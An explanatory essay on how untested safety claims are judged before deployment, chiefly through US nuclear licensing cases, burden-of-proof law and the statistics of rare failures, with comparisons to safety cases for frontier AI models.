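# Who must prove an untested safety claim before deployment, and how outsiders can question it

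## Licensing, safety cases and the people involved

Companies that build nuclear reactors, sell new medicines or design airliners usually have to persuade a government agency that the product is safe before the public depends on it. But some safety features only matter in conditions that nobody has yet produced, such as a severe accident in a plant that has not been built. The company then argues from smaller tests, calculations and experience with similar designs, and someone else has to decide how far to believe it. Industries differ a good deal in who decides and in whether doubters outside the company get a hearing. Developers of the most capable AI systems now make untested safety claims too, but the procedures for judging them are much less settled.

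Suppose a company wants to run a reactor whose emergency cooling needs no pumps. If the power fails, hot fluid rises, cool fluid sinks, and the circulation carries heat out of the core. The company's engineers have seen this work in a laboratory rig but never at full scale. A rancher four miles from the site doubts that the reactor will behave like the rig.

### The people in a licensing case

In the United States the company applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses civilian reactors. As the applicant, it makes the safety claims. Under the traditional procedure it applies first for a permit to build the reactor and later for a licence to operate it. Mondaq's *TerraPower Successfully Navigates The NRC Permitting Process* (2026) describes a real plant between those two steps, a reactor in Wyoming with a passive liquid-sodium cooling system. The NRC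 voted to issue the construction permit in March 2026. Construction has begun, but TerraPower still needs an operating licence before it can generate power.

In the staff review, the agency's engineers check the application against the regulations. The review ends in a Safety Evaluation Report, which summarizes the plant's expected effect on public health and safety, according to an older NRC fact sheet. The independent Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards also reviews the design, but its role is only advisory. Its members meet the applicant and the staff during the review, then send their findings to the head of the agency by letter, according to another NRC fact sheet.

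That committee's scope is shrinking. A May 2025 executive order, cited on the agency's page *Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards*, required the NRC to cut the committee's functions to the legal minimum. In November 2026 the NRC issued a rule confining the committee to "novel or noteworthy" safety issues, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) reported. The rule takes effect in February 2027 unless the agency receives significant adverse comments. An untried cooling system would presumably still count as novel, so the rancher probably keeps this second expert review. Under the rule, the committee no longer routinely reviews licence renewals, and it loses its authority to recommend a new safety rule and get an answer within 90 days.

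To take a formal part in the case, the rancher must become an intervenor, an outside person or group that joins the proceeding as a party. For that he needs at least one contention, a specific, supported objection that he wants decided. A licensing board hears contentions. Its legal and technical judges come from a panel that NRC's *ASLBP Responsibilities* calls the agency's independent trial-level body. The five-member Commission that runs the agency can review the board's decisions. The Commission must also arrange a hearing on every construction permit, even when nobody objects. NRC (2026) notes in a policy statement that such "uncontested" hearings have at times consisted entirely of written submissions from the applicant and the staff.

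A case similar to the rancher's arose in Texas, but the dispute was over the fuel instead of the cooling system. Long Mott Energy, a subsidiary of the chemical company Dow, applied in March 2025 to build four gas-cooled reactors of 80 megawatts each at Dow's Seadrift site. Nuclear News' *NRC board to hear challenges to Dow's Long Mott application* (2026) reports that an environmental group, San Antonio Bay Estuarine Waterkeeper, petitioned to intervene. One of the group's members actually lives on a cattle ranch less than four miles away. The licensing board described the dispute in the NRC's *Memorandum and Order (Ruling on Intervention Petition)* (2026). Long Mott Energy relies on fuel particles with layered coatings that should hold in radioactive material during an accident. The group's expert, Edwin Lyman, replied that a loss of coolant could keep the fuel above 1,800 °C, whereas experiments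 had shown it to be stable only up to 1,600 °C. He said particle failures could rise tenfold or more at the higher temperature.

Nobody ruled on whether Lyman was right. The application at first contained no schedule for testing the fuel, and the staff, which takes its own positions before the board, agreed that a narrow part of the group's objection deserved a hearing. The staff changed its mind after the company added a schedule. The board held that the application no longer lacked a schedule. It dismissed as speculation the group's argument that the tests could not finish before the plant did, in 2033, and admitted only objections about the company's finances. According to a later brief to the Commission by Long Mott Energy (2026), the company then supplemented its application, and in June 2026 the board dismissed the last of those objections as moot and closed the case. The group asked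 the Commission to step in. In an August order, the NRC's five commissioners dealt with an appeal by the company and left the group's petition to be decided separately. The agency approved the construction permit on 9 November, according to Port Lavaca Wave's *NRC approves construction permit for X-energy and Dow project*. The company must still apply for an operating licence.

A neighbour who objects to a reactor will face new hearing procedures in proceedings that the NRC announces from 3 December 2026. National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) calls them the most significant change since 2004. Hearings used to wait until the staff had finished its technical review. Under the new procedures, they start as soon as practicable after the board admits a contention, and the NRC's general counsel expects them to end no later than the staff review does, as The Vanguard USA's *NRC sets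 six-month limit for some contested hearings* (2026) reported. An intervenor may therefore have to argue the case before the staff has published its conclusions.

### Four forms of approval

A society can license a risky product, let the maker certify it, cover it with a general rule that an agency writes after public comment, or allow its release without approval. Only licensing and rulemaking give outsiders a formal role before the decision, and those roles are very different.

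Under a licensing system, an agency examines a particular product and the company waits for approval. Even strict licensing does not by itself give neighbours a say. Outsiders can take part in American reactor cases because section 189a of the Atomic Energy Act requires the NRC to offer a hearing to people whose interests a licence may affect.

American carmakers certify their own vehicles. The government writes the safety standards, the manufacturer declares that a model meets them, and sales begin without any official approving it. An outsider who doubts the declaration has no formal role in certification, but can complain or sue once the car is on the road.

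In rulemaking, an agency publishes a draft, anyone may comment, and the final text binds a whole class of applicants. In October 2026 the NRC finished a rule that lets companies reuse test data from military and Energy Department reactor projects. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reported nearly 140 submissions, some from critics who feared the rule would lower safety standards. The agency reworded the draft in response and added a subsection confirming that the standards stay the same. Comments also led the NRC to drop a plan to bar non-lawyers from representing organisations at hearings. Commenters can therefore influence a rule, but they cannot question a witness or get a ruling on a specific reactor.

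The two procedures also limit each other. Long Mott Energy wanted an exemption from a rule on applicants' finances, arguing mainly that the rule does little for safety. The licensing board answered that it could not find a general rule unnecessary, because only the Commission makes rules. The same limit applies to a neighbour who thinks that a reactor meets the rules but that the rules are too weak, so a licensing hearing is the wrong place to make that argument.

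Where a company needs no approval, it decides when to release its product. Most software is released this way. Outsiders can look at the product before release only if the company consents or some other law gives them the right to.

### What a safety case is

An applicant with an untested cooling system must use what it already knows to argue that the system is safe. It can set out this reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The claim is what the applicant wants others to accept. The evidence is what it has measured, calculated or observed, and the argument explains why the evidence is enough to support the claim.

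For the pumpless reactor, to use invented figures, the claim might be that the fuel stays below 1,600 °C if all power fails at full output and no operator intervenes. The argument would be that a shut-down core still produces heat, but less every hour, while natural circulation removes more heat as the core gets hotter. The company calculates that removal overtakes production at 1,450 °C. Its evidence would be measurements from a rig one-tenth the size, a computer model that correctly predicted those measurements, and furnace tests of the fuel.

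The rancher can accept all of these measurements and still object that the argument relies on an untested assumption, that fluid in the full-size vessel will circulate in the same pattern as fluid in the rig. A stack of test reports would have hidden that assumption. Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) insist in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that neither a collection of relevant information nor a checklist of good practices is a safety case, because neither explains why the system is safe enough. They also ask that a safety case state its scope, meaning the conditions under which its argument holds. If the company later raises the reactor's output, the old case no longer applies.

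The safety case comes from British nuclear regulation. A fire at the Windscale plutonium works in 1957 led to the country's first Nuclear Installations Act and to a nuclear inspectorate, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK celebrates 40 years of regulation*. The *Nuclear Installations (Licensing and Insurance) Act 1959* introduced site licensing. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) dates the formal introduction of the safety case to 1965. Buhl and colleagues give a slightly later account, saying that accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s discredited the older practice of checking designs against fixed rules. Their account probably fits the safety case's spread to other industries better than its nuclear origin.

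An undated archival text, *Licensing of PWR's in the United Kingdom*, helps explain why the idea took hold there. The inspectorate published general principles but no detailed rulebook, so a utility could not show that its plant was safe by meeting a list of requirements. It had to argue that the plant was safe, and the inspectors examined that argument in detail and advised on changes before issuing a licence. American applicants also write long safety analyses, but disputes over them stay closer to the text of the regulations. Waterkeeper lost part of its case in Texas because it relied on NRC guidance documents when the board wanted evidence that a binding rule had been breached.

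Britain's nuclear regulator is now the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR). Its licence conditions still require the operator to produce an adequate safety case for any operation that may affect safety, and to review it periodically. ONR says in separate guidance that the case must demonstrate that the operator has reduced nuclear risks "so far as is reasonably practicable".

Safety cases are popular, but it is hard to say how well they work. Buhl and colleagues, who favour them, concede that there is little empirical evidence either way, though most practitioners think them effective. Feakins and colleagues, who come from safety engineering, warn of "paper safety", in which a company writes a safety case to confirm a decision it has already made.

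That risk depends partly on who writes the safety case, who reviews it and who decides. The company almost always writes it, since it knows the design best. In Britain the regulator both reviews the case and decides. In the American system the staff and the advisory committee review it, the licensing board rules on contentions, and the five commissioners make the final decision within the agency. Buhl and colleagues also describe an arrangement without a regulator. The developer writes the case, an internal or external reviewer checks it, and the company's board of directors decides. If the reviewer is internal, everyone involved works for or runs the company, which wants approval.

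### Frontier AI and what counts as deployment

Buhl and colleagues sketch a safety case that an AI company could make for a frontier AI model, a system that is at least as capable as the best existing ones and can do a wide variety of tasks, from writing software to answering questions about biology. The claim is that the model poses no unacceptable risk of catastrophe, which they define for illustration as a yearly chance of one in ten million or more of causing an event with at least 1,000 deaths. The argument is that the model could not cause such harm even if it tried. The evidence includes tests of dangerous capabilities and reports from outsiders who have tried to make the model misbehave. The developer must write a new case once the model has improved beyond a stated margin.

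Deployment, in their usage, means releasing a system to certain users or using it for certain real tasks. A developer may publish the model for anyone to download, or keep it on its own servers and sell access. It may also deploy the model internally, where staff use it to write code or run experiments before any customer sees it. Buhl and colleagues say safety cases could also inform the decision to deploy internally. A review that begins shortly before public release may concern a model that the company has already been using for some time. A reactor's owner, by contrast, may not run it at all before receiving the operating licence. Feakins and colleagues would start even earlier than internal deployment, because they think safety cases for AI concentrate on the moment of release and neglect earlier design and training decisions. They contrast this with an aircraft engine, which is safe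 to fly because of how engineers designed it, with tests forming only part of the argument.

Three questions have to be settled before an untested safety claim about a reactor or an AI model can support a decision. The first is who must analyse the claim. The second is who carries the burden of proof, meaning who loses if doubt remains after the analysis. The third is whether people outside the company can demand a hearing, documents or answers from its experts, or must rely on what the company chooses to publish. In Texas, the objection to the fuel failed before any hearing on the evidence, so the board never had to decide who should lose if the evidence on the coatings was evenly balanced.

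## When a safety claim is untested and what can replace a test

A safety claim is untested if nobody has shown the feature working under the conditions the claim covers, even after years of laboratory work on that feature. The Texas dispute was about fuel at 1,800 °C, 200 degrees above the range in which experiments had shown it to be stable. If Long Mott Energy had claimed only that its fuel was stable up to 1,600 °C, the existing experiments would have come close to testing the claim directly.

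Most untested claims are supported by some tests, and how much those tests help depends on what the engineers still have to infer. The company with the pumpless reactor might test each part of its cooling system separately. But a valve that opens every time on a bench can still stick in the plant when the hot pipe around it expands, so these tests leave the interactions between parts untested.

A small rig contains the whole system but does not reproduce all of the physics. A vessel one-tenth as tall, with the same proportions, has ten times as much wall for each litre of fluid, so it loses heat far more easily than the real one. Engineers can correct for this with a calculation, but somebody has to check it. The company might also run a substitute test, for example with water instead of liquid sodium or electric heaters instead of fuel. It then has to argue that the substitute behaves like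 the real thing in the respect that matters, as AI developers must when they test a model on an artificial task.

After this work, the claim about the full-size reactor is still, strictly, untested. But it is much better supported than a claim based on a calculation that nobody has compared with any measurement.

### What the nuclear rules accept

The NRC lets an applicant assemble evidence about a reactor's safety features instead of testing a prototype. Section 50.43(e) of its regulations gives this choice for reactors that differ significantly from the water-cooled designs the agency licensed before 1997, or that rely on passive or otherwise innovative safety features.

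An applicant that assembles evidence must use analysis, suitable test programmes, experience or a combination of these to demonstrate how each safety feature performs and that the features' effects on one another are acceptable. There must also be enough data on the features to check the computer models behind the safety analysis. The data must cover normal operation, sudden changes such as a pump failure, and specified accidents, including the conditions in a core that has settled after several rounds of refuelling.

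The data requirement removes most of the freedom that the word "or" appears to give a company to demonstrate a cooling system by calculation alone. A model of natural circulation is acceptable only if somebody has measured natural circulation over a wide enough range to check the model's accuracy. The invented rig from the earlier example would count towards this because its measurements matched the model's predictions, but the staff would still have to judge whether one-tenth scale is enough. The regulation requires a "sufficient" range without defining it, and much of the argument in a real case is likely to be about that word.

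The alternative is to test a prototype plant over the same range of conditions. The eCFR defines a prototype as a power plant used to test new safety features. It resembles the final design in features and size but may have extra protection. Because people may live near the plant, the NRC can add requirements for its site, safety equipment and operation during testing. This is the closest thing to a real test, but the company has to pay for a whole plant.

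Since 29 April 2026, companies have also been able to apply under Part 53, a newer set of rules for reactors of any type. Section 53.440(a)(1), in eCFR's *Design requirements*, also requires the applicant to demonstrate that each design feature does its job, but it lists prototype testing alongside analysis and operating experience as one kind of evidence. The applicant must consider interactions throughout the plant and the conditions that a feature will meet over the plant's lifetime. For example, a cooling channel may narrow over thirty years. Unlike section 50.43(e), the paragraph has no separate condition about data for checking computer models.

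Neither section specifies how many tests the applicant must run or how low the failure rate must be. The NRC sets such numbers for some narrower problems. Under Part 53, a company that stores fuel without the usual system for detecting an accidental chain reaction must show, at 95 percent probability and 95 percent confidence, that the fuel stays safely short of one. For a new cooling system, NRC staff must decide case by case what counts as a demonstration.

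### How many trials a small failure rate needs

Simple arithmetic explains why the rules leave so much room for analysis. Suppose the company builds its cooling system at full size, starts it 300 times and sees no failures. If the system fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of 300 successes in a row is (1 − p)^300. That chance is about 4.9% when p is 1%, and smaller when p is higher. The engineers can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is no higher than about 1%.

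That figure is an upper limit. The true rate might be one in a million, but 300 trials are too few to show that. The 95% confidence means that a system with a failure rate of 1% or more would pass this test less than one time in twenty. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 1%.

When n is large, the upper limit after n trials without a failure is roughly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A claim of one failure in 10,000 therefore needs about 30,000 trials without a failure. At one trial a day, that takes 82 years, and a single failure raises the requirement to about 47,000 trials. Buhl and colleagues give an illustrative limit for AI of a yearly chance of catastrophe below one in ten million. Testing that limit this way would take about 30 million years of operation without a catastrophe.

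After 300 trials, the pumpless reactor's engineers are still a factor of 100 short of demonstrating a failure rate of one in 10,000, and they must close the gap by analysis. They might install two cooling loops, either of which can do the whole job. If each loop fails one time in 100, and the failures are independent, both fail one time in 10,000. But suppose that one time in 1,000 a common cause, such as a shared design error, disables both loops. The combined failure rate is then about 11 in 10,000, eleven times the claimed rate. Testing each loop separately would probably never reveal the common cause, which is a good reason for Section 50.43(e) to cover the effects of safety features on one another.

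The arithmetic also assumes that the trials are independent and representative of the conditions in the claim. Both assumptions are doubtful for passive cooling. Natural circulation follows the same physics on every run, so 300 runs at the same temperature in the same clean pipes may provide little more evidence than one. Failure is more likely to come from differences between the test and the plant, such as deposits, a warped pipe or an unusual sequence of faults.

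The company would learn more by spreading its 300 runs over many temperatures, power levels and partial blockages, and seeing where the computer model is wrong. It could then no longer claim the 1% figure, unless the mix of test conditions matched those the plant will operate in. That seems a reasonable trade, and it is close to what the NRC encourages by demanding data.

### Permission to build before the proof is complete

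A company does not need all this evidence to start building. Section 50.43(e) applies to operating licences and several kinds of design approval, but not to construction permits. Under section 50.35(a), the NRC may issue a construction permit while research on a safety feature continues.

The applicant must have described the proposed design and identified its main safety features. It can leave technical information for the final safety analysis report if that information can reasonably wait. According to the passage reproduced by FindLaw, the applicant must also identify any features that still need research and set out a programme reasonably designed to resolve the safety questions about them. The NRC also needs "reasonable assurance" that these questions will be resolved by the latest completion date in the application and that the plant can operate at the site without undue risk.

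That deadline helps explain why the missing test schedule mattered in Texas. Without a schedule, the NRC would have had little basis for expecting the fuel tests to finish in time. In Part 53, eCFR's *Contents of applications for construction permits; technical information* similarly requires an applicant with an undemonstrated feature to supply a plan that gives "reasonable confidence" that the demonstration will be ready for the operating licence application.

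There is a sensible case for allowing this. A plant without fuel cannot have a nuclear accident, so construction by itself exposes nobody to the untested risk. A company may also need to complete the detailed design and order real components before it can run the most informative tests. The worry arises later, when the agency has to judge a finished plant.

The courts settled the legal question in 1961, in a case about a reactor on Lake Erie, about 35 miles from the centre of Detroit. The Power Reactor Development Company wanted to build a fast breeder, which produces new fuel as it runs. In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission, the NRC's predecessor, gave the company a provisional construction permit. According to *Atomic Energy Law*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, several labour unions intervened, claiming that the reactor would endanger their members' health, safety and property. The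 Commission held hearings and upheld the permit in 1959, but an appeals court set it aside.

The U.S. Supreme Court restored the permit in *Power Reactor Development Co. v. Electricians* (1961). The majority read the Atomic Energy Act as setting out the same two steps that TerraPower is following now, a permit and then an operating licence. Before allowing operation, the Commission had to find that the reactor would adequately protect public health and safety. At the permit stage it could make a weaker finding, that a reactor "of the general type proposed" could run at that location without undue risk.

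Justice William O. Douglas dissented, joined by Justice Hugo Black. He argued that the Act treats a construction permit as a licence and requires a finding of adequate protection only in its section on licence applications. Under the section on construction permits, which has no safety standard of its own, a company that finishes a plant conforming to the Act receives an operating licence unless someone shows good cause against it. Douglas concluded that the Commission had to settle safety before anyone started building.

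He also argued that once a company had invested millions, the momentum would be on its side, and no agency would want to be responsible for a "white elephant". The majority replied that the company was building at its own risk, and that the Court could not assume the Commission would exceed its powers when it decided on the operating licence.

These arguments partly address different questions, because the majority was describing the Commission's legal freedom to refuse a licence, while Douglas was predicting what officials would do with a finished plant in front of them. An agency can have full power to refuse a licence and still interpret an ambiguous test result more favourably when refusal would leave an expensive building unused. The company did get its operating licence, and in 1966 part of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose metal plate blocked the coolant, but these events offer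 little evidence of whether the investment influenced the decision to license the reactor.

Section 50.35(a) gives some protection against this pressure because the applicant must list its open safety questions before it builds. Reviewers can later check the answers against that list, which makes the questions harder to forget, but the pressure to accept a weak answer remains.

TerraPower's plant at Kemmerer, Wyoming, is now at this intermediate stage. Power Magazine's *A Historic First* (2026) reported that the commissioners, in authorising the construction permit, stressed that the decision "does not constitute approval of the design". They found no safety aspects that would preclude the permit, a much narrower finding than that the plant is safe to run. The NRC expects several features to improve on earlier sodium-cooled reactors, including a system to limit earthquake loads on the core.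 It also points out that the sodium is at low pressure, so pressure would not drive radioactive material out of the reactor. These are still predictions, because nobody has run the plant yet.

The NRC will therefore decide whether to approve the design at the operating licence stage. TerraPower's subsidiary must submit a final safety analysis report describing the plant as built, and the NRC must then decide whether there is reasonable assurance that the plant can operate safely. Because section 50.43(e) applies at that stage, the subsidiary must also finish demonstrating the plant's new safety features.

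The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, has raised safety concerns about the sodium coolant and the pace of the first-stage review, according to Tan (2026), in *Feds greenlight TerraPower nuclear construction in southwest Wyoming*. The NRC finished that review in 18 months instead of the planned 27. Speed alone is weak evidence of a poor review, but a quick permit makes the second decision more important. The company plans to finish construction by the end of February 2031. If the NRC has serious doubts by then, the power station will already be built, which is the situation Douglas described.

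The Texas project may avoid some of that pressure for a while. NRC's *Final Safety Evaluation Related to the Long Mott Energy, LLC, Construction Permit* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the staff found reasonable assurance, "based on the preliminary design", that the final design would have an adequate safety margin. Dow has the permit but has not decided to build. Chemical Processing's *Dow's Texas Nuclear Project Receives NRC Construction Permit* reports that the company expects to consider a preliminary investment decision in 2027. If fuel results arrive before the final decision, Dow can still cancel the project fairly cheaply.

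### Test data from government reactors

Under the NRC's October 2026 rule, a company can also use military or Energy Department test data from another reactor as evidence. The rule carries out part of a May 2025 executive order that called for a faster route to approval for designs those departments had tested. The applicant must address any differences in design, site, hazards or safety assumptions between the government reactor and the commercial one.

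In the April draft, NRC (2026) proposed adding the new provision to section 50.43(e) as a third option, which an application could meet by including "consideration of relevant information" from a government-authorised design that had "demonstrated the ability to function safely". The draft joined the options with "or", so an applicant could have argued that it no longer had to demonstrate the performance of each feature. Beyond Nuclear (2026) and twelve other groups objected that the proposal changed the safety standard.

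They had a point about the draft's wording. In the final rule, the NRC put the provision in a new section, 50.43(f), and described it as a way to show what section 50.43(e) already requires. An applicant must now explain how the earlier authorisation satisfies section 50.43(e) itself, so government test data can help to meet the old standard but do not replace it. The Part 53 counterpart is an addition to section 53.440(a)(1). The rule was due to take effect on 25 November, according to an investor newsletter article, *The NRC Will Stop Re-Testing Reactors the Government Already Ran* (Gayed, 2026). The wording may not last long, because the NRC's *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices* proposes wider changes to Part 50 and several other parts of the regulations.

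Other objections were about independence. FedScoop reported that the sceptics included the Union of Concerned Scientists and two state energy bodies, from Oregon and New York. Opponents argued that military or Energy Department data might be classified, and that the rule could in effect bypass independent civilian oversight. They also pointed out that government reactors may operate under different risk thresholds and containment practices. The NRC replied that the rule does not hand its functions to any other agency or let it "forego an independent review".

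How reassuring that is depends on what an independent review includes. In April the NRC said it expected not to repeat the other departments' technical reviews where they covered the same issues. Its engineers could presumably check whether an Energy Department analysis applies to the commercial plant without redoing it. That saves work and is reasonable if the original reviewers were careful, but if they missed a mistake, the NRC could miss it too.

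The executive order pushes towards this lighter kind of checking. In its April notice, the NRC described the order as directing that its review of such designs "shall focus solely" on new risks. In the October notice, the agency changed "shall" to "should" and wrote that the order "contemplates" a faster pathway, rather than "requires" one. The change may be small, but it leaves the agency a little more room to reopen a question that another department has answered.

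The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which supported the rule, also wanted clearer limits. It endorsed the NRC's promise of no "rubber stamping" and asked for more guidance on how the pathway would work for a company's first plant. The agency issued guidance on 23 November, but following it is voluntary, according to The Vanguard USA's *NRC Issues Pathway for DOE-Tested Reactors, Radiant FONSI* (2026).

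The test data available so far would provide little support for a claim about emergency cooling. Five reactors authorised by the Energy Department started a sustained chain reaction between June and August 2026, but Gayed notes that all five tests were at zero or low power. Such a test can show that the chain reaction starts and stops as the designers predicted, but it produces very little heat, so it barely tests whether a full-power core will stay cool after the pumps stop. A company that cites one of these reactors still has to support its cooling claim with other tests and analysis.

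If the company has not filled the gap, someone at the NRC has to notice. According to FedScoop, Commissioner Bradley Crowell told a congressional hearing in May that the agency had been losing its most senior and experienced people, and that interns and fellows would replace them. The White House's 2027 budget proposal would cut nearly 200 more full-time posts.

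## Who carries the burden of proof

If the evidence about a reactor's cooling system is mixed, someone still has to decide whether to license the reactor. Legal rules determine in advance which side loses in that situation. Lawyers call this the burden of proof, but they use the phrase for two different duties.

The party with the burden of persuasion has to convince the decision-maker, and it loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. The burden of production is lighter: a party meets it by presenting enough evidence to make an issue worth considering. The standard of proof is how convincing the evidence must be for the party with the burden of persuasion to win. In most civil cases, the standard is the preponderance of the evidence, which means that the party's claim must be more likely true than not.

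Under the Administrative Procedure Act, the 1946 statute on how federal agencies make rules and decide cases, "the proponent of a rule or order has the burden of proof" unless another statute provides otherwise (5 U.S.C. 556(d)). Congress did not specify which burden it meant, and the Supreme Court did not settle the question until 1994.

The Court dealt with the standard of proof first, in *Steadman v. SEC* (1981). The Securities and Exchange Commission had barred a mutual fund manager from the industry for fraud, and he argued that such a heavy penalty required clear and convincing evidence. The Court disagreed and read the same section of the Act, which requires "reliable, probative, and substantial evidence" for an order, as setting the preponderance standard.

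*Director, OWCP v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994) decided who loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. Under the Labor Department's "true doubt" rule, disabled coal miners and harbour workers who claimed benefits won such cases. The department argued that "burden of proof" in the Administrative Procedure Act meant only the burden of production. The Court held that in 1946, when the Act was passed, the phrase ordinarily meant the burden of persuasion, so a claimant had to lose if the evidence was evenly balanced.

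In a reactor case, the company is the proponent because it wants the order. Whether the Act's formal hearing rules bind reactor hearings is debatable. They cover hearings that a statute requires to be "on the record", and the Morgan Lewis law firm's blog post *NRC Introduces Major Overhaul of Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) mentions such a requirement for uranium enrichment plants, in contrast with reactors. This hardly affects who has the burden of proof, because the NRC's own rule, 10 CFR 2.325, places it on the applicant or the proponent of an order unless the presiding officer orders otherwise. The hearing procedures that took effect in December 2026 do not change the standards for obtaining a licence, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026).

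In a contested case today, the company also has to persuade the board when it applies for its operating licence. Justice Douglas had feared that a finished plant would get one unless somebody showed good cause against it. Once the plant is running, if the NRC orders the owner to modify it and the owner contests the order, the agency's staff is the proponent and has the burden of proof.

### One disputed claim from start to finish

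Suppose the company with the pumpless reactor claims that its fuel will peak at 1,450 °C after a total loss of power, safely below the 1,600 °C limit. The company has the burden of persuasion from the day it applies.

The rancher thinks the claim is wrong, but his opinion alone won't get him a hearing. He finds an engineer who argues that in a vessel ten times as tall as the test rig, hot fluid could settle in a stagnant layer at the top and slow the circulation. The engineer cites a published experiment in which this happened and calculates a peak temperature of 1,650 °C. Without this evidence, the board would not have considered stagnant layers. The evidence would probably meet the burden of production, though the rules on contentions add further conditions.

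In a 1973 decision on the Midland plant in Michigan, an appeal board of the Atomic Energy Commission said that once the intervenor has made a credible initial case, the applicant has to rebut it as part of the burden it has carried all along. So the company submits a simulation in which the layer breaks up within minutes. The rancher's engineer replies that nobody has checked the simulation against a vessel of that size. The NRC staff testifies that it finds the simulation plausible.

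The company wins on this issue only if the board finds its account at least slightly more convincing than the engineer's. If the board cannot tell which account is more likely, the company loses, even though the rancher has not shown that the reactor is dangerous. The company could still get a licence, perhaps by accepting a limit on the reactor's power until measurements in the real vessel settle the question. If the rancher had carried the burden of persuasion, the same evenly balanced evidence would have produced a licence without that limit.

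Evidence is rarely exactly balanced, as the Supreme Court noted in *Schaffer v. Weast* (2005), a case about special education. Ties are probably less rare for untested safety features. If the two sides have only a test rig, a simulation and one awkward experiment between them, the evidence may well not settle the question.

### What "reasonable assurance" adds

To grant an operating licence, the NRC must find "reasonable assurance" that the plant can run without endangering the public. The company has to prove by a preponderance of the evidence that this assurance exists, so much of the caution comes from what it has to prove. This is more demanding than applying the preponderance standard directly to whether the reactor is safe, which would allow a plant that is only 51% likely to be safe.

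For example, it would be reckless to open a bridge after showing only that it will more likely than not carry its heaviest expected load. It would be much more sensible to open it after showing that it can more likely than not carry twice that load. The standard of proof is the same in both cases, but in the second the builder has to prove a safety margin.

Reasonable assurance does not mean certainty. In a 1976 case about the North Anna plant in Virginia, a federal appeals court rejected the argument that it requires proof beyond a reasonable doubt. The NRC has also refused to express the standard as a percentage, and the leading case on that point concerns rust.

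### The Oyster Creek drywell

In July 2005, AmerGen, the operator of Oyster Creek in New Jersey, applied to run the country's oldest operating nuclear plant for another twenty years. A steel shell about 100 feet tall, called the drywell, enclosed the reactor vessel and was meant to withstand the pressure and heat of an accident. Water had leaked into a bed of sand around the lower part of the shell and corroded the steel. Workers removed the sand and coated the steel in 1992, but by then parts of the shell were much thinner than designed.

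The dispute was about measurements, because nobody could test the shell by causing an accident. The company planned to check the thickness with ultrasound every four years. A coalition of citizens' groups argued that this was not often enough, because the condition of the shell, the corrosive environment and the rate of corrosion were all uncertain. The thinnest section averaged about 0.800 inches, and according to the company's analysis it needed 0.736 inches to prevent buckling. That left a margin of 0.064 inches, which corrosion of 0.016 inches a year would use up between two inspections.

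The licensing board heard two days of testimony in September 2007. Its decision, NRC (2007), put the burden of proof on AmerGen, as section 2.325 does. The judges found that AmerGen "has demonstrated" that its measurements and the rest of its programme for managing ageing gave reasonable assurance that the shell would keep its safety margin. They did not ask whether the groups had proved the shell unsafe.

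The groups asked the NRC's commissioners to review the decision. They argued, among other things, that the company should have to show an adequate thickness with 95% confidence instead of relying on average readings. This could change the result. If the average of 0.800 inches had a standard error of 0.04 inches (an invented figure), the average would still pass, since it is well above 0.736 inches. But the lower 95% confidence limit would be 0.800 − 1.645 × 0.04, or about 0.734 inches, which would narrowly fail.

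The Commission rejected the argument in its 2009 decision, CLI-09-7. It held that reasonable assurance depends on sound technical judgement about the particular case and on compliance with the regulations, not on a 95% or any other fixed confidence level. The company had to meet the ordinary preponderance standard.

This view has some merit. A confidence level describes the error in a set of measurements, and much of the evidence at Oyster Creek was of another kind. The new coating, for example, made further corrosion less likely, but an ultrasound gauge could not measure by how much. The required thickness of 0.736 inches also included a safety factor of two against buckling under the heaviest normal load, so an average slightly below it would not have meant a collapse. Requiring 95% confidence for everything could exclude a company with strong evidence that isn't statistical.

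The drawback is that outsiders cannot tell in advance how much uncertainty is too much. The groups had a definite test in mind and lost under a standard that set no number. The NRC does use numbers where it finds them workable, as for stored fuel under Part 53. It could have required a confidence level for the thickness readings alone and left the coating to judgement.

The case was also closer than the outcome suggests. AmerGen had promised a three-dimensional computer analysis of the shell, including studies of how far uncertainty about the size of the thinned areas affected the margins, as an NRC filing describes. The company had to notify the staff if the shell fell short. Anthony Baratta, one of the board's three judges, wanted to require such studies, and the Commission asked for further briefs on whether AmerGen's promise covered the ones he wanted. The Commission then ruled for the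 company three to one, according to *NRC Decision Clears Way for Oyster Creek Nuclear Plant Renewal*, a news story reposted by the advocacy group Three Mile Island Alert.

A federal appeals court upheld the renewal in 2011. According to Courthouse News, the court said that the majority had relied on facts in the record and "reasonably applied their technical expertise". This was deferential review, in which the judges asked whether the NRC's conclusion was reasonable and did not reweigh the evidence. Under such review, a good deal depends on what the agency itself finds convincing. The agency had repeated in NRC (2009) that the shell met the engineering code. The plant closed in 2018 without the shell ever facing the accident it was built for, so we cannot learn from its later history who was right.

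### Claims that nobody contests

The opponents in the drywell case had an expert, but most safety claims in an application are never challenged by one, and section 2.325 does not formally apply to those claims. It belongs to a group of rules that covers contested cases and excludes almost all uncontested ones, according to eCFR's *Rules of General Applicability*.

A hearing does not fill the gap, because if the rancher's contention is about stagnant layers, the board does not also review the valves and the fuel coatings. According to the NRC's 2009 digest of hearing practice, a board need not do its own research or review the whole application from scratch, and it may rely on uncontradicted evidence from the staff and the applicant. It can call its own witnesses, but only after giving the parties every fair chance to clarify their testimony and explaining why it cannot decide without more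 help. It has no duty to find experts for an intervenor who lacks them.

That leaves the staff review. NRC's *Policy Statement on Mandatory Hearings for Reactor Licensing* (2026) says the staff has "prime responsibility for technical fact-finding on uncontested matters". The company still has to satisfy the staff's engineers, who can ask for more information and withhold a favourable finding. But no opposing expert points out what the staff has missed.

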